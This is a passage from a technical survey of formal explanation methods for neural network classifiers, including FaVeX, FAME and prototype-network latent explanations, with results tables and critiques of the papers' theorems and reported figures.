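The second explanation does not meet the paper's definition because its invariant set, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, is not maximal. Condition 1 requires that the verifier cannot free any other feature along with these five, but in the standard run the same verifier proved that features 1 to 5 and 8 can all vary together.

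The version published at ECOOP (2026), a programming-languages conference, nevertheless includes a theorem that FaVeX always returns a verifier-optimal explanation. According to the proof, the result meets all three conditions "by construction". The example in the same paper is a counterexample, so the theorem is false as stated. The first version of the paper did not contain the theorem, but its example broke condition 1 in the same way. That example used assumed outcomes instead of a real network.

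The proof does not account for the fact that FaVeX never tests feature 8 with the invariant features alone. Once feature 7 has timed out, feature 8 can become invariant only if the verifier proves a region that contains the one it has just failed to prove. This is unlikely, so R mostly stops growing after the first unknown feature.

Moving feature 8 into R afterwards would not repair the result, because features 1 to 5, 7 and 8 together have a counterexample and condition 2 would fail. FaVeX could avoid this by taking features 1 to 5 first and then 8, 9, 6 and 7. Feature 8 would then be invariant and feature 9 would time out. Counterexamples exist for features 6 and 7, and if the verifier finds them again, all three conditions hold with R = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8}, U = {9} and C = {6, 7}. This explanation has three features instead of four.

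Every proof in the verifier-optimal run covers all the invariant features found so far, so C ∪ U is still always sufficient. This is the part of the theorem that matters most for safety. Losing maximality has little effect on images, where verifier-optimal explanations were less than 3% larger than standard ones with the same order, a difference of one to seven pixels on average.

More seriously, a feature in C can be unnecessary, as feature 8 is. This is because, unlike in a minimal explanation, the counterexample for a feature in C may also change unknown features, which the explanation holds fixed.

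### Results on large networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the new definition on two convolutional networks, CNN-3 with about 25,000 ReLUs and CNN-7 with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. Both had been trained to make robustness proofs easier. FaVeX computed both kinds of explanation, and each query had a limit of 60 seconds. The table gives averages over ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

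| Network, dataset, ε | Standard: pixels | Standard: time | Verifier-optimal: C + U | Verifier-optimal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | 248 | 2,690 s | 160 + 94 | 613 s |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461 | 8,984 s | 210 + 252 | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | 452 | 14,318 s | 207 + 249 | 4,447 s |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 731 | 25,487 s | 467 + 266 | 6,533 s |

The standard explanations contain no pixel with a counterexample, even after seven hours of computation per image on CNN-7. The verifier-optimal ones take less than two hours and include 467 such pixels. They are faster because a counterexample ends a query early, while an undecided query can run until the time limit. (Some undecided queries must have ended sooner. At 60 seconds each, 731 of them would have taken twelve hours.)

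Most of this saving comes from the new definition rather than the faster search. The next table compares the search strategies when they all compute verifier-optimal explanations. Times are in seconds.

| Network and dataset | One at a time | Binary search | + leaf reuse | + restricted attack | + stop after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 1,165 | 1,027 | 1,041 | 728 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,374 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
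| CNN-7, MNIST | 7,980 | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

On CIFAR-10 with CNN-7, testing one pixel at a time takes 6,869 seconds. The complete FaVeX reduces the runtime by only 5%, compared with 44% on MNIST.

Binary search is slower than testing one pixel at a time in three of the four rows, because so many pixels stay fixed that most batches fail and only add verifier calls. Abandoning batches after the first failure removes most of this overhead and is the only technique that helps in every row.

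Leaf reuse makes almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs. A split that helped one query is likely to help the next in a network with 100 ReLUs, but probably not in one with 230,000. Storing many leaves can even increase the runtime. On CNN-3 with MNIST, FaVeX took 613 seconds when it kept at most 25 leaves and 786 seconds when it kept them all.

The restricted attack still works well on MNIST, where it raises the number of pixels with counterexamples on CNN-7 from 151 to 196 and cuts the time by 41%. On CIFAR-10 it raises the number only from 467 to 468, probably because the ordinary attack had already found nearly all the counterexamples that either attack could find.

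### What the ranking adds

The verifier-optimal explanations are no smaller than the standard ones. On CNN-7 they cover 58% of an MNIST digit and 72% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, too much to show a person what the network relies on, so any advantage for a reader must come from the division into C and U. De Palma and colleagues call the features in C more important to the classification, but their evidence is a few sample images, including a digit on which these pixels suggest a recognisable change into another digit.

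The nine-feature example is a reason to doubt the ranking. For the same network and input, the order that De Palma and colleagues use makes feature 7 unknown and puts features 8 and 9 in C. The order that satisfies the definition puts feature 7 in C, makes feature 9 unknown and leaves feature 8 out of the explanation.

Images show the same dependence. For CIFAR-10 on CNN-7, switching from the α-CROWN order to the interval order barely changes the size of the explanation (733 to 729 pixels), but C grows from 467 to 513. Early in the order, a pixel that the verifier can't free is likely to become unknown, because the region is still far from a counterexample. Later, when many unknown pixels are already varying, a similar pixel is more likely to end up in C, so the ranking partly reflects the traversal order.

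It also depends on the computer's speed, since a faster computer settles more queries in 60 seconds. Even a setting that should affect only speed can move pixels from one set to the other. When De Palma and colleagues raised the cap on stored leaves from 25 to 500 for MNIST on CNN-7, the average size of C fell from 207 to 186 pixels. With only three images, a difference of this size between two methods could easily be chance.

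The perturbation radii also make the large-network results hard to generalise. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained to be robust at ε = 2/255, but the explanations use radii four times as large for CNN-3 (8/255) and eight times as large for CNN-7 (16/255). At the training radius, many images would probably have an empty explanation. But 16/255 is far outside the range in which training made proofs easy, so the large unknown set may be partly due to the radius as well as the size of the network.

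For a sufficient explanation of a large network, the verifier-optimal version is still the better choice. It takes about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10, is almost the same size, and separates the pixels that the verifier could not decide about from those with a counterexample. The counterexamples are also useful in themselves because each is a real input that the network classifies differently. But the labels are not a reliable measure of importance while they depend so much on the order. Boumazouza and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by freeing many features at once.

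## Freeing many features at once with linear bounds (March 2026)

FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations) decides about many features in one step instead of going through them in a fixed order. Boumazouza and colleagues consider traversal orders circular, because choosing a good one requires knowing which features matter. A verifier's yes or no applies only to the set of features it has just tested, but the linear bounds behind that answer also limit how much each feature can contribute to a change of prediction. FAME adds up these limits to find a large set of features that can all be free at once.

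### Why freeing is harder than fixing

As in the parallel searches described earlier, an algorithm can fix every feature that fails its test at once, but it can't free all the features that pass. In the four-feature example, which is linear, adding the separate losses of features 1 and 2 (0.6 and 0.5) is enough to show that they can't both be free. With hidden layers, even the sum can mislead. Take two features with the margin

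0.5 − 10 · max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.1)

and again let ε be 0.1. If only one feature moves, the input of the ReLU never rises above zero, so the margin stays at 0.5 and each feature appears to cost nothing. If both move by 0.1, the ReLU outputs 0.1 and the margin falls to −0.5. A safe method therefore needs bounds that hold while the features move together.

### The batch certificate

For each rival class i, CROWN computes a linear function that lies above the rival's lead, meaning its score minus the score of the predicted class, throughout a region Ω:

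leadᵢ(x′) ≤ Wᵢ · x′ + wᵢ for every x′ in Ω

Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the actual input x, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that moving feature j can add to it. If the feature can move by ε in both directions, cᵢⱼ is ε times the size of its coefficient in Wᵢ. It is never negative, because a feature can always keep its actual value and add nothing. The batch certificate for a set of features A is

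Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rival classes i, of bᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼ for j in A

If Φ(A) ≤ 0, every feature in A can be free. To prove this, take any input x′ in Ω that differs from x only in features from A. Moving from x to x′ raises the linear function for class i by at most the sum of the contributions cᵢⱼ. The lead of class i at x′ is therefore at most bᵢ plus that sum, which is at most Φ(A), so no rival overtakes the predicted class. (Excluding ties as well requires Φ(A) < 0.)

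The four-feature example has one rival, with b = −1.0 and contributions of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Φ({1, 3}) is −0.1, so features 1 and 3 can be free together. Φ({1, 2}) is 0.1, so the certificate fails for features 1 and 2. Once CROWN has computed the linear functions, checking another set takes only a few additions.

In a network with hidden layers, the linear function is usually too high even at x, which uses up part of the margin before any feature moves. In the two-feature example, the input of the ReLU ranges from −0.3 to 0.1 when both features can move. The upper line of the relaxation has height 0.05 at x, where the ReLU outputs 0. The factor of 10 turns this into an error of 0.5, which is the whole margin, so b is 0 and the certificate frees neither feature, although freeing either one alone is safe.

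### Filling the knapsack

Finding the largest set of features that satisfies the certificate is a knapsack problem. Each rival class has a capacity of −bᵢ, each feature uses some of every capacity, and the goal is to fit in as many features as possible. With a single rival, it is optimal to take the features that use the least capacity first. In the four-feature example, this frees features 4, 3 and 2 and returns {1}, the minimum explanation. With two or more rivals, the problem is NP-hard. Boumazouza and colleagues solve it either exactly, with a mixed-integer solver, or with a greedy rule.

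For each feature, the greedy rule calculates the fraction of the capacity for each rival class that freeing the feature would use, and takes the largest of these fractions. It then frees the feature whose largest fraction is smallest, if it fits, and moves on to the next. The following example has two rival classes.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for rival class 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
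| Cost for rival class 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Largest ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |

The rule frees feature 3 first, which leaves a capacity of 0.45 for each class. Feature 1 then needs 0.6 for class 1 and feature 2 needs 0.6 for class 2, so neither fits and the explanation is {1, 2}. The best solution frees features 1 and 2, which together use 0.7 of each capacity, so the explanation is {3}. A poor greedy choice makes the explanation larger but never unsound, because every set the rule returns satisfies the certificate.

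The paper's appendix describes another weakness, in which two features fail the certificate separately but pass together. This cannot happen with one set of linear bounds. Contributions are never negative, so adding a second feature cannot bring Φ back down to zero, and if no single feature passes, no larger batch does either.

### Limiting how many features change

FAME gets tighter bounds by computing them over a smaller region, where each feature can still move by up to ε but at most m features can differ from their actual values at once. The region includes every choice of m features, so FAME does not have to decide in advance which ones to test.

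The worst case of a linear function over the full box adds up the contributions of all the features, but with the limit it adds up only the m largest. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) proves that this sum gives the exact minimum and maximum, including for colour images, where a pixel has several values. In the four-feature example with m = 2, the largest possible loss falls from 1.55 to 1.1. A verifier can apply the same rule to every hidden neuron, which narrows the neurons' ranges and leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. In the two-feature example with m = 1, the ReLU always outputs 0. The capacity rises from 0 to 0.5, both costs fall to zero, and FAME can free one of the two features.

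Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen developed their bounds to verify networks against attacks that change only a few pixels, each to any value. The bounds made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on the hardest benchmarks of an existing verifier. The advantage shrinks as m grows. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) say in *FocusBranch* that such bounds alone are too loose once many pixels can change. Their verifier therefore splits the problem into regions that limit the number of changes outside a chosen set of pixels, much like the regions FAME uses after its first round. With five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the test cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier verifier.

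A proof over the limited region is enough for an explanation as long as the batch contains at most m features, because any input that changes only those features lies inside the region. All the features in the batch can still change at once, by the full ε, and the final guarantee is the usual one.

The published pseudocode can break this condition. It adds a feature whenever the batch holds at most m, so the batch can grow to m + 1. In the two-feature example with m = 1, it would free both features, and the prediction could change. The test should require fewer than m features in the batch.

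### Repeating the step

Increasing m allows a larger batch but loosens the bounds. FAME tries every m from 1 to the number of features still fixed and keeps the largest batch it finds. In the next round, all the features freed so far can move, along with at most m others. FAME computes new bounds for this region, looks for another batch, and stops when a round frees no more features.

Later rounds must also count the contributions of features freed earlier, because those features can still vary. Read literally, the pseudocode starts every round with an empty batch and counts only the new features. In the four-feature example, it would free features 2, 3 and 4 in the first round and feature 1 in the second, since 0.6 is less than 1.0, and so wrongly return an empty explanation. The proofs in the appendix apply the certificate to the whole free set, which is sound.

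When no batch is left, FAME tests the remaining features with CROWN, one at a time or by binary search. The one-at-a-time version restarts whenever it frees a feature. This could take up to 307,720 bound computations for an MNIST digit, but Boumazouza and colleagues report that the number is usually much closer to one per feature. They call the result an abstract minimal explanation, meaning that CROWN cannot prove that any further feature can be free, though a stronger verifier might.

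This last step takes a traversal order as an input, so FAME does not eliminate the order, contrary to its abstract. The greedy rule also orders features, ranking them by their effect on linear bounds much as VERIX+ does, but it updates the ranking after every round. This is an improvement, because a feature's effect depends on which others are already free. But another rule could still lead to a different explanation, so the result is no more reliable as a map of important pixels than the result of deletion.

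### Cheap checks before exact ones

In a second phase, FAME looks for features that CROWN kept fixed unnecessarily. It first runs quick attacks on the fixed features. If an attack finds a counterexample for a feature, that feature is necessary. VERIX+ then tests the remaining features with the complete verifier Marabou. If every Marabou call finishes, the final explanation is minimal.

Airbus, where several of FAME's designers work, had already used this sequence of cheap and exact checks to verify networks. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, describe a network that predicts 81 stress values in an aircraft structure from 216 load values. Such networks could help to plan maintenance for individual aircraft, because full simulations are too slow for everyday use. The verifier has to prove that changing the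 loads by up to 5% changes no large stress value by more than 5%. (Values of 10 or less may change by up to 1.)

The pipeline starts with attacks, then uses CROWN, and sends only the undecided cases to a mixed-integer solver. For a lightly trained network, the attacks disproved stability at 442 of 1,000 test points. CROWN proved it at 554 of the other 558, which left four for the solver. The whole run took 16.6 seconds, compared with 267 for the solver alone. For a network trained for longer, 23 cases reached the solver, and the pipeline took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the solver alone. Those 23 cases took 307 of the 320 seconds, so the speedup depends mostly on how few cases the attacks and CROWN leave undecided.

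Ducoffe and colleagues also ran the pipeline with one stage removed. On the longer-trained network, it took 580 seconds without CROWN and 827 seconds without attacks. On the lightly trained network, leaving out CROWN made little difference (19.8 seconds), because the exact solver starts by computing its own bounds.

These experiments tested stability but did not compute explanations. The slides *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) give preliminary results for explanations of MNIST digits. The pipeline reduced the number of calls to the exact verifier from 784 to 143 and the time from 3,877 to 1,783 seconds, while the average explanation size stayed at 112 pixels. Adding batches roughly halved the calls to the incomplete verifier and reduced the time to 496 seconds.

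### Results on four small networks

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+ on four of the networks from the VERIX+ experiments, with radii of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. They call the networks medium to large, but each has only 20 ReLUs. The table gives the average number of fixed pixels and average time per explanation, excluding images whose prediction is robust with every pixel free.

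| Method | MNIST-FC | MNIST-CNN | GTSRB-FC | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERIX+ alone | 280.2, 13.9 s | 159.8, 56.7 s | 313.4, 56.2 s | 338.3, 185.0 s |
| One round, exact knapsack | 441.1, 4.4 s | 181.2, 5.6 s | 236.9, 9.7 s | 372.7, 12.5 s |
| One round, greedy | 448.4, 0.35 s | 190.3, 0.51 s | 243.2, 0.97 s | 379.3, 1.35 s |
| Repeated rounds, exact knapsack | 229.7, 14.3 s | 124.9, 12.4 s | 331.8, 12.3 s | 322.4, 17.6 s |
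| Repeated rounds, greedy | 225.1, 8.8 s | 122.1, 5.6 s | 332.7, 5.3 s | 322.4, 7.4 s |
| Pixels still undecided after attacks | 44.2 | 104.1 | 11.9 | 219.6 |
| Repeated rounds, greedy, then VERIX+ | 224.4, 13.7 s | 113.5, 33.8 s | 332.7, 9.3 s | 322.4, 138.1 s |

FAME does best on GTSRB-CNN, where repeated greedy rounds fix 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while VERIX+ fixes 338 in 185 seconds. On MNIST, the complete pipeline returns explanations 20% and 29% smaller than VERIX+'s, though it saves almost no time on MNIST-FC.

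The abstract claims "consistent gains in both explanation size and runtime", but FAME's explanations on GTSRB-FC are larger than those of VERIX+ (333 pixels against 313), although FAME is much faster. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute such cases to CROWN, which is weaker than Marabou and so frees fewer features. Loose bounds may have led the search to a larger explanation, but almost none of the 333 pixels remain only because CROWN could not free them. The attacks proved about 321 of them necessary, and Marabou then freed only 0.08 pixels per image on average.

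On the same network, a single greedy round fixes only 243 pixels and takes one second, so repeating the rounds makes the explanation larger on average. The algorithm as described cannot do this, because its first round tries every m, including the largest, which imposes no limit, and later rounds only free more features. Either the implementation differs from the description or the averages cover different images. Because a single round is so fast, a user can run both versions and keep the smaller explanation.

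The greedy rule is the better choice in practice. In a single round, it fixes at most about nine pixels more than the exact solver and is 9 to 13 times as fast. Over repeated rounds, it does slightly better than the exact solver on both MNIST networks, because freeing the largest batch in one round may limit how many features can be freed in the next.

On GTSRB-CNN, FAME's set of 322 pixels was smaller than the 338-pixel explanation from VERIX+ even before any exact check. A set that is not minimal can be smaller than a minimal one. In the earlier example, where feature A can change the prediction only together with B, C or D, the set {B, C, D} is minimal. The set {A, B} is smaller, even though it is not minimal because A alone is sufficient.

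Boumazouza and colleagues also measure the distance to minimality, the number of features that separate FAME's set from the closest minimal explanation inside it. They report averages of 44 for MNIST-FC and 104 for MNIST-CNN. These figures are only upper limits, because they count every pixel still undecided after the attacks. VERIX+ then removed only 0.7 and 8.6 pixels on average. If Marabou finished every call, FAME's sets were much closer to minimal than reported. On GTSRB-CNN, the second phase took 131 seconds and removed nothing, though it may have supplied the missing proof of minimality.

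### A residual network and the claim to be first

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier from the verification competition. It is a residual network, so some connections skip layers. They used 100 images and a radius of 2/255, and counted each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature. VERIX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory.

A single greedy round freed only 5.5 pixels on average, because the bounds over the whole region were loose. Repeated rounds freed 476, almost half of the image, and took 32 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. This improvement from recomputing the bounds is the strongest evidence for the method.

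But the paper gives an average of only 241 free pixels for the full pipeline, which leaves 783 fixed. The pipeline's extra step tests the remaining features and can only free more of them, so it cannot explain the drop. The "final safety checks" mentioned in the paper may have rejected some of the freed sets, or the two averages may cover different images. Until this is clear, 241 is the safer figure to quote.

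FAME is not the first method to explain networks of this size, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe it as the first to scale to large networks while reducing explanation size. The layer sizes of ResNet-2B imply that it has a few thousand ReLUs, but Wu and colleagues explained a convolutional network with 106,416 in 2022, and De Palma and colleagues explained one with about 230,000 in December 2025. Boumazouza and colleagues also describe their ResNet results as, to their knowledge, the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. FAME may be the first method to produce verified explanations for a residual network.

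The results do not show whether FAME or FaVeX is better on large networks. FaVeX was faster and fixed fewer pixels on the smaller of its two CIFAR-10 networks, even at four times the radius, but that network's training had made it easier to verify. ResNet-2B was trained with adversarial examples, which makes a network harder to attack but not necessarily easier to verify. The methods could also be combined, since Boumazouza and colleagues expect FAME to free more pixels with tighter bounds such as α-CROWN, which FaVeX uses to order its features.

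## Explanations in latent space and in additive networks (November 2025–August 2026)

FAME and FaVeX speed up the computation of pixel explanations, but they still have to bound every hidden layer of the network, and they still return a set of pixels. The structure of some networks makes part of this work unnecessary. Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with stored parts of training images, and an algorithm can certify an explanation in terms of these comparisons without calling a verifier. Additive networks give each input feature its own small network, so an algorithm can find a minimum explanation with only a few verifier calls on the whole model.

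### How a prototype network classifies an image

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, explain the predictions of ProtoPNet, the design that most later prototype networks follow. An encoder first turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. For the bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset, the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 patches. The network also stores prototypes, usually ten per class, and each prototype is the vector of a patch from a training image. The network measures the distance d between every patch and every prototype and converts it into a similarity:

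log((d² + 1) / (d² + c))

Here c is a tiny constant, and the similarity rises as the distance falls. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch in the image, and each class score is a weighted sum of the activations.

In the paper's running example, a network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives the last layer's weights and the activations for one photograph.

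| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3. black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 4. royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 5. royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. (The names are only there to make the example readable. A real prototype is a vector without a name.)

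ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the k most active prototypes. With k = 1, it shows only the royal beak. This is not a sufficient explanation, because activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 have the same top prototype with the same activation, yet give emperor a higher score (137) than royal (115).

### Fixing the most active prototypes

A list of the k most active prototypes also limits the prototypes that are not on it, because none of them can be more active than the last one listed. Soria and colleagues use this limit to check whether the list is sufficient. With activations a₁ to a₅, the emperor's lead over the royal penguin is

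10a₁ + 10a₂ + 2a₃ − 10a₄ − 15a₅.

In the worst case, every prototype that favours the emperor has its highest allowed value and every prototype that favours the royal penguin has its lowest. If the explanation fixes only a₄ = 8, the other activations can be anywhere from 0 to 8. The emperor's lead can then reach 80 + 80 + 16 − 80 = 96, and the check fails. If the explanation also fixes a₂ = 3, the other three activations can be at most 3. The emperor's lead is then at most 30 + 30 + 6 − 80 = −14, so the royal penguin stays ahead by at least 14 and the two prototypes together are sufficient.

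The second prototype on the list is evidence for the emperor penguin. It belongs in the explanation because its activation is low and no prototype further down the list can have a higher one. The explanation therefore contains two exact activations and an upper bound on the other three, but a user who sees only two pictures of penguin parts would miss the bound.

The last layer is linear, as in the four-feature example, and each activation's worst value does not depend on the others, so no solver is needed. Checking each rival class takes one weighted sum. The algorithm adds prototypes in order of activation until the predicted class beats every rival even in the worst case. It returns the shortest such list, though a different kind of condition might need fewer values.

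### Bounding similarities with geometry

The top-k check ignores where the prototypes lie in latent space. If two prototypes are far apart, a patch that is very close to one cannot also be close to the other. Soria and colleagues use this by building explanations from pairs of a patch and a prototype. An explanation fixes the similarity, and therefore the distance, of each pair it contains. Geometry then limits the distances for all other pairs.

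The simpler method uses the triangle inequality. If a patch lies at distance r from prototype P, and P lies at distance D from prototype Q, then the distance from the patch to Q is between |D − r| and D + r. The distances between prototypes are part of the trained network, so the algorithm can compute them in advance. When the explanation fixes several distances for a patch, each gives limits on the distance to Q, and the algorithm keeps the tightest.

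The other method combines distances. Suppose P₁ and P₂ are 5 apart and the patch is 3 from P₁ and 4 from P₂. These three points form a right-angled triangle with an area of 6. Its height above the side of length 5 is 2 × 6/5 = 2.4, and the foot of this height is √(3² − 2.4²) = 1.8 from P₁. Every position that fits both distances lies 2.4 from that foot, so a sphere of radius 2.4 around it contains all of them. Soria and colleagues prove that no smaller sphere does. If the explanation fixes a third distance for the patch, the algorithm combines this sphere with that distance in the same way.

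Adding a pair to the explanation never increases the sphere's radius, but it does not necessarily improve the limits on the distance to every prototype. The paper concludes from the radius alone that each new approximation is necessarily better than the last, which is not true of all these limits. The table compares the limits on the distance to a third prototype in two positions, with P₁ at (0, 0) and P₂ at (5, 0).

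| Third prototype | Triangle, P₁ only | Triangle, P₁ and P₂ | Sphere | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at (1.8, 10) | 7.2 to 13.2 | 7.2 to 13.2 | 7.6 to 12.4 | 7.6 to 12.4 |
| at (10, 0) | 7 to 13 | 7 to 9 | 5.8 to 10.6 | 8.5 |

The sphere gives the exact range in the first position but is worse than the triangle inequality in the second, where fixing the distance to P₂ lowers the smallest possible distance from 7 to 5.8. A smaller distance means a higher similarity, so adding a pair can undo a successful proof. An implementation can avoid this by keeping the tightest limits found at any step.

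### Growing and pruning the explanation

With either kind of bound, the algorithm makes two passes. The forward pass adds pairs one at a time, starting with the closest patches and prototypes. After each addition it updates the limits on the similarities, bounds each activation by the highest limits over all patches, and repeats the linear check. It stops when no rival class can win. A variant takes the patches in turn, so that the explanation does not describe one patch in detail and leave others unconstrained. Every patch needs at least one fixed distance, because a patch without one could match any rival's prototype perfectly.

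The backward pass then runs the deletion algorithm on these pairs, using a weighted sum instead of the verifier, and marks as necessary each pair it has to keep.

The number of steps grows with the square of the explanation's length, whereas a single verifier call can take exponential time. Polynomial time can still be long, because a CUB-200 network with 2,000 prototypes and 49 patches has 98,000 prototype-patch pairs, and the square of that is almost ten billion.

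Soria and colleagues call the result subset-minimal, which here means that their bounds cannot certify anything smaller. Tighter bounds might allow further removals, as with the abstract explanations in earlier sections. Even this weaker guarantee may not hold for the sphere method, because it permanently marks pairs as necessary. That is valid only if removing other pairs can never tighten the limits, and the second row of the table is a counterexample.

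### How many comparisons a proof needs

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. The table gives average explanation sizes, first for correct and then for incorrect predictions. Sizes are in prototypes in the top-k column and in pairs in the other two. The averages for the two geometric methods are over five random images per class on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Patches | Top-k | Triangle | Sphere |
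|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 8.8 / – | 6.2 / – | 675 / – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 37 / 62 | 6.6 / 19 | 8.9 / 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 868 / 941 | 277 / 394 | 574 / 820 |
| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 194 / 526 | 395 / 974 | over two days |
| Oxford Pets | 49 | 68 / 123 | 749 / 18,130 | over two days |
| Stanford Cars | 49 | 12 / 141 | 992 / 31,634 | over two days |
| CUB-200 | 49 | 217 / 352 | 671 / 98,000 | over two days |

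ProtoPNet typically shows about ten prototypes, but the average proof needs more on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original explanations are misleading for these networks. The averages do not quite support "nearly all". Correctly classified cars need only 12 prototypes on average, so ten may well be enough for many of them.

The two kinds of count are not directly comparable. An activation is a maximum over all patches, so fixing one prototype's activation also limits its similarity to every patch. Soria and colleagues therefore multiply top-k sizes by the number of patches when they compare methods. On that scale, the 217 prototypes for a correctly classified bird become 10,632 pairs, far more than the triangle method's 671. A person reading the explanation would still probably prefer 217 prototypes to 671 pairs.

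Incorrect predictions need larger explanations on every dataset with errors in the sample, as Wu and colleagues also report for pixels. On CUB-200 and Oxford Pets, the triangle method had to include every possible pair. Such an explanation is close to trivial, because two thousand distances normally determine a patch's vector completely, and the proof then covers only images that the encoder maps to the same vectors as the original.

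The MNIST figure of 6.2 pairs is hard to reconcile with the method, because the grid has 16 patches and a later paper from the same group gives the number of patches as the minimum size for geometric explanations.

### Cosine, softmax and Gaussian similarities

Many newer prototype networks do not use Euclidean distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) works out bounds for several of them. The top-k method applies unchanged because it needs only the activations and their lowest possible value.

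TesNet measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One minus the cosine does not obey the triangle inequality, but the angle itself does. If a patch has similarity s to a prototype, and that prototype has similarity t to another, the patch's similarity to the other prototype lies between

st − √(1 − s²)√(1 − t²) and st + √(1 − s²)√(1 − t²).

With s = 0.8 and t = 0.6, this gives a range from 0 to 0.96, which rules out very little. Tighter limits come from intersecting caps on the surface of a sphere, much as the earlier method intersects spheres. Both methods assume all vectors have length 1.

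In networks with Gaussian prototypes, each prototype has a centre and a spread. If the spread is the same in all directions, the algorithm can convert a similarity into a Euclidean distance, use the sphere method, and convert the resulting bounds back into similarities. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity over all patches from its maximum, and the algorithm bounds the maximum and the average separately.

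PIP-Net allows a simpler argument because it applies a softmax to each patch, so the patch's similarities to all prototypes are positive and sum to 1. If the explanation fixes similarities that add up to 0.9, every other prototype can have a similarity of at most 0.1 for that patch. Soria and colleagues call this the simplex method.

The weights in PIP-Net's last layer are also non-negative and mostly zero, and the sparse method relies on this. It first fixes every prototype that has a weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. For each rival, it assumes that every prototype not yet fixed has the maximum activation of 1. Suppose the predicted class scores 6 and a rival has three unfixed prototypes with weights 4, 3 and 2, so the rival could reach 9. If the first of these has an actual activation of 0.05, fixing it lowers the rival's limit to 0.2 + 3 + 2 = 5.2, which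 is below 6 and proves that the rival cannot win. The explanation then includes a prototype that is almost absent from the image, because its low activation rules out the rival.

The next table gives average sizes on Oxford Flowers and average times on CUB-200. Relative size is the share of all prototypes for the top-k and sparse methods, and the share of all pairs for the others.

| Network | Method | Size, Flowers | Relative size, Flowers | Time, CUB-200 |
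|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | top-k | 199 | 19.5% | 1.0 s |
| ProtoPNet | triangle | 5,273 | 32.3% | 214 s |
| ProtoPNet | sphere | 675 | 4.1% | 2,447 s |
| PIP-Net | top-k | 135 | 17.6% | 1.0 s |
| PIP-Net | sparse | 103 | 13.5% | 1.1 s |
| PIP-Net | simplex | 250 | 0.2% | 50 s |
| TesNet | top-k | 295 | 28.9% | 2.1 s |
| TesNet | triangle | 10,438 | 64.0% | timeout |
| TesNet | caps | 187 | 1.1% | timeout |
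| Gaussian | top-k | 257 | 25.2% | 0.3 s |
| Gaussian | triangle | 1,022 | 6.3% | timeout |
| Gaussian | sphere | 931 | 5.7% | timeout |

On Oxford Flowers, PIP-Net with the sparse method has the smallest explanations, with 103 prototypes, and takes 0.075 seconds. Its accuracy is 80.5%, compared with 82.8% for ProtoPNet. On CUB-200, PIP-Net's top-k explanations need 18 prototypes on average. These results support Soria and colleagues' conclusion that sparse last layers without negative weights suit formal explanation. But their statement that PIP-Net has the smallest explanations on all datasets does not hold for Oxford Pets. PIP-Net's smallest explanations there contain 30 prototypes, while TesNet's top-k explanations contain 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if TesNet has ten per class, and take 0.027 seconds.

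The paper recommends comparing networks by relative size, but this measure favours networks with many possible pairs. The simplex method's relative size of 0.2% is far lower than the sparse method's 13.5%, but its explanations contain 250 items instead of 103, because PIP-Net has more than 100,000 pairs on Oxford Flowers. Adding useless prototypes would lower the relative size without making any explanation easier to read. Absolute size matters more to a reader, and a hundred image parts with exact similarity values are still too many to take in.

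The ProtoPNet results also differ considerably between the two papers. On Oxford Flowers, the average size for the triangle method is 547 in the first paper and 5,273 in the second, which uses a different trained network. The sphere method does better than the triangle method on all three datasets in the second paper, but worse on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the first. One trained network per dataset is too little evidence to say which geometric method is better.

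### Which images the proof covers

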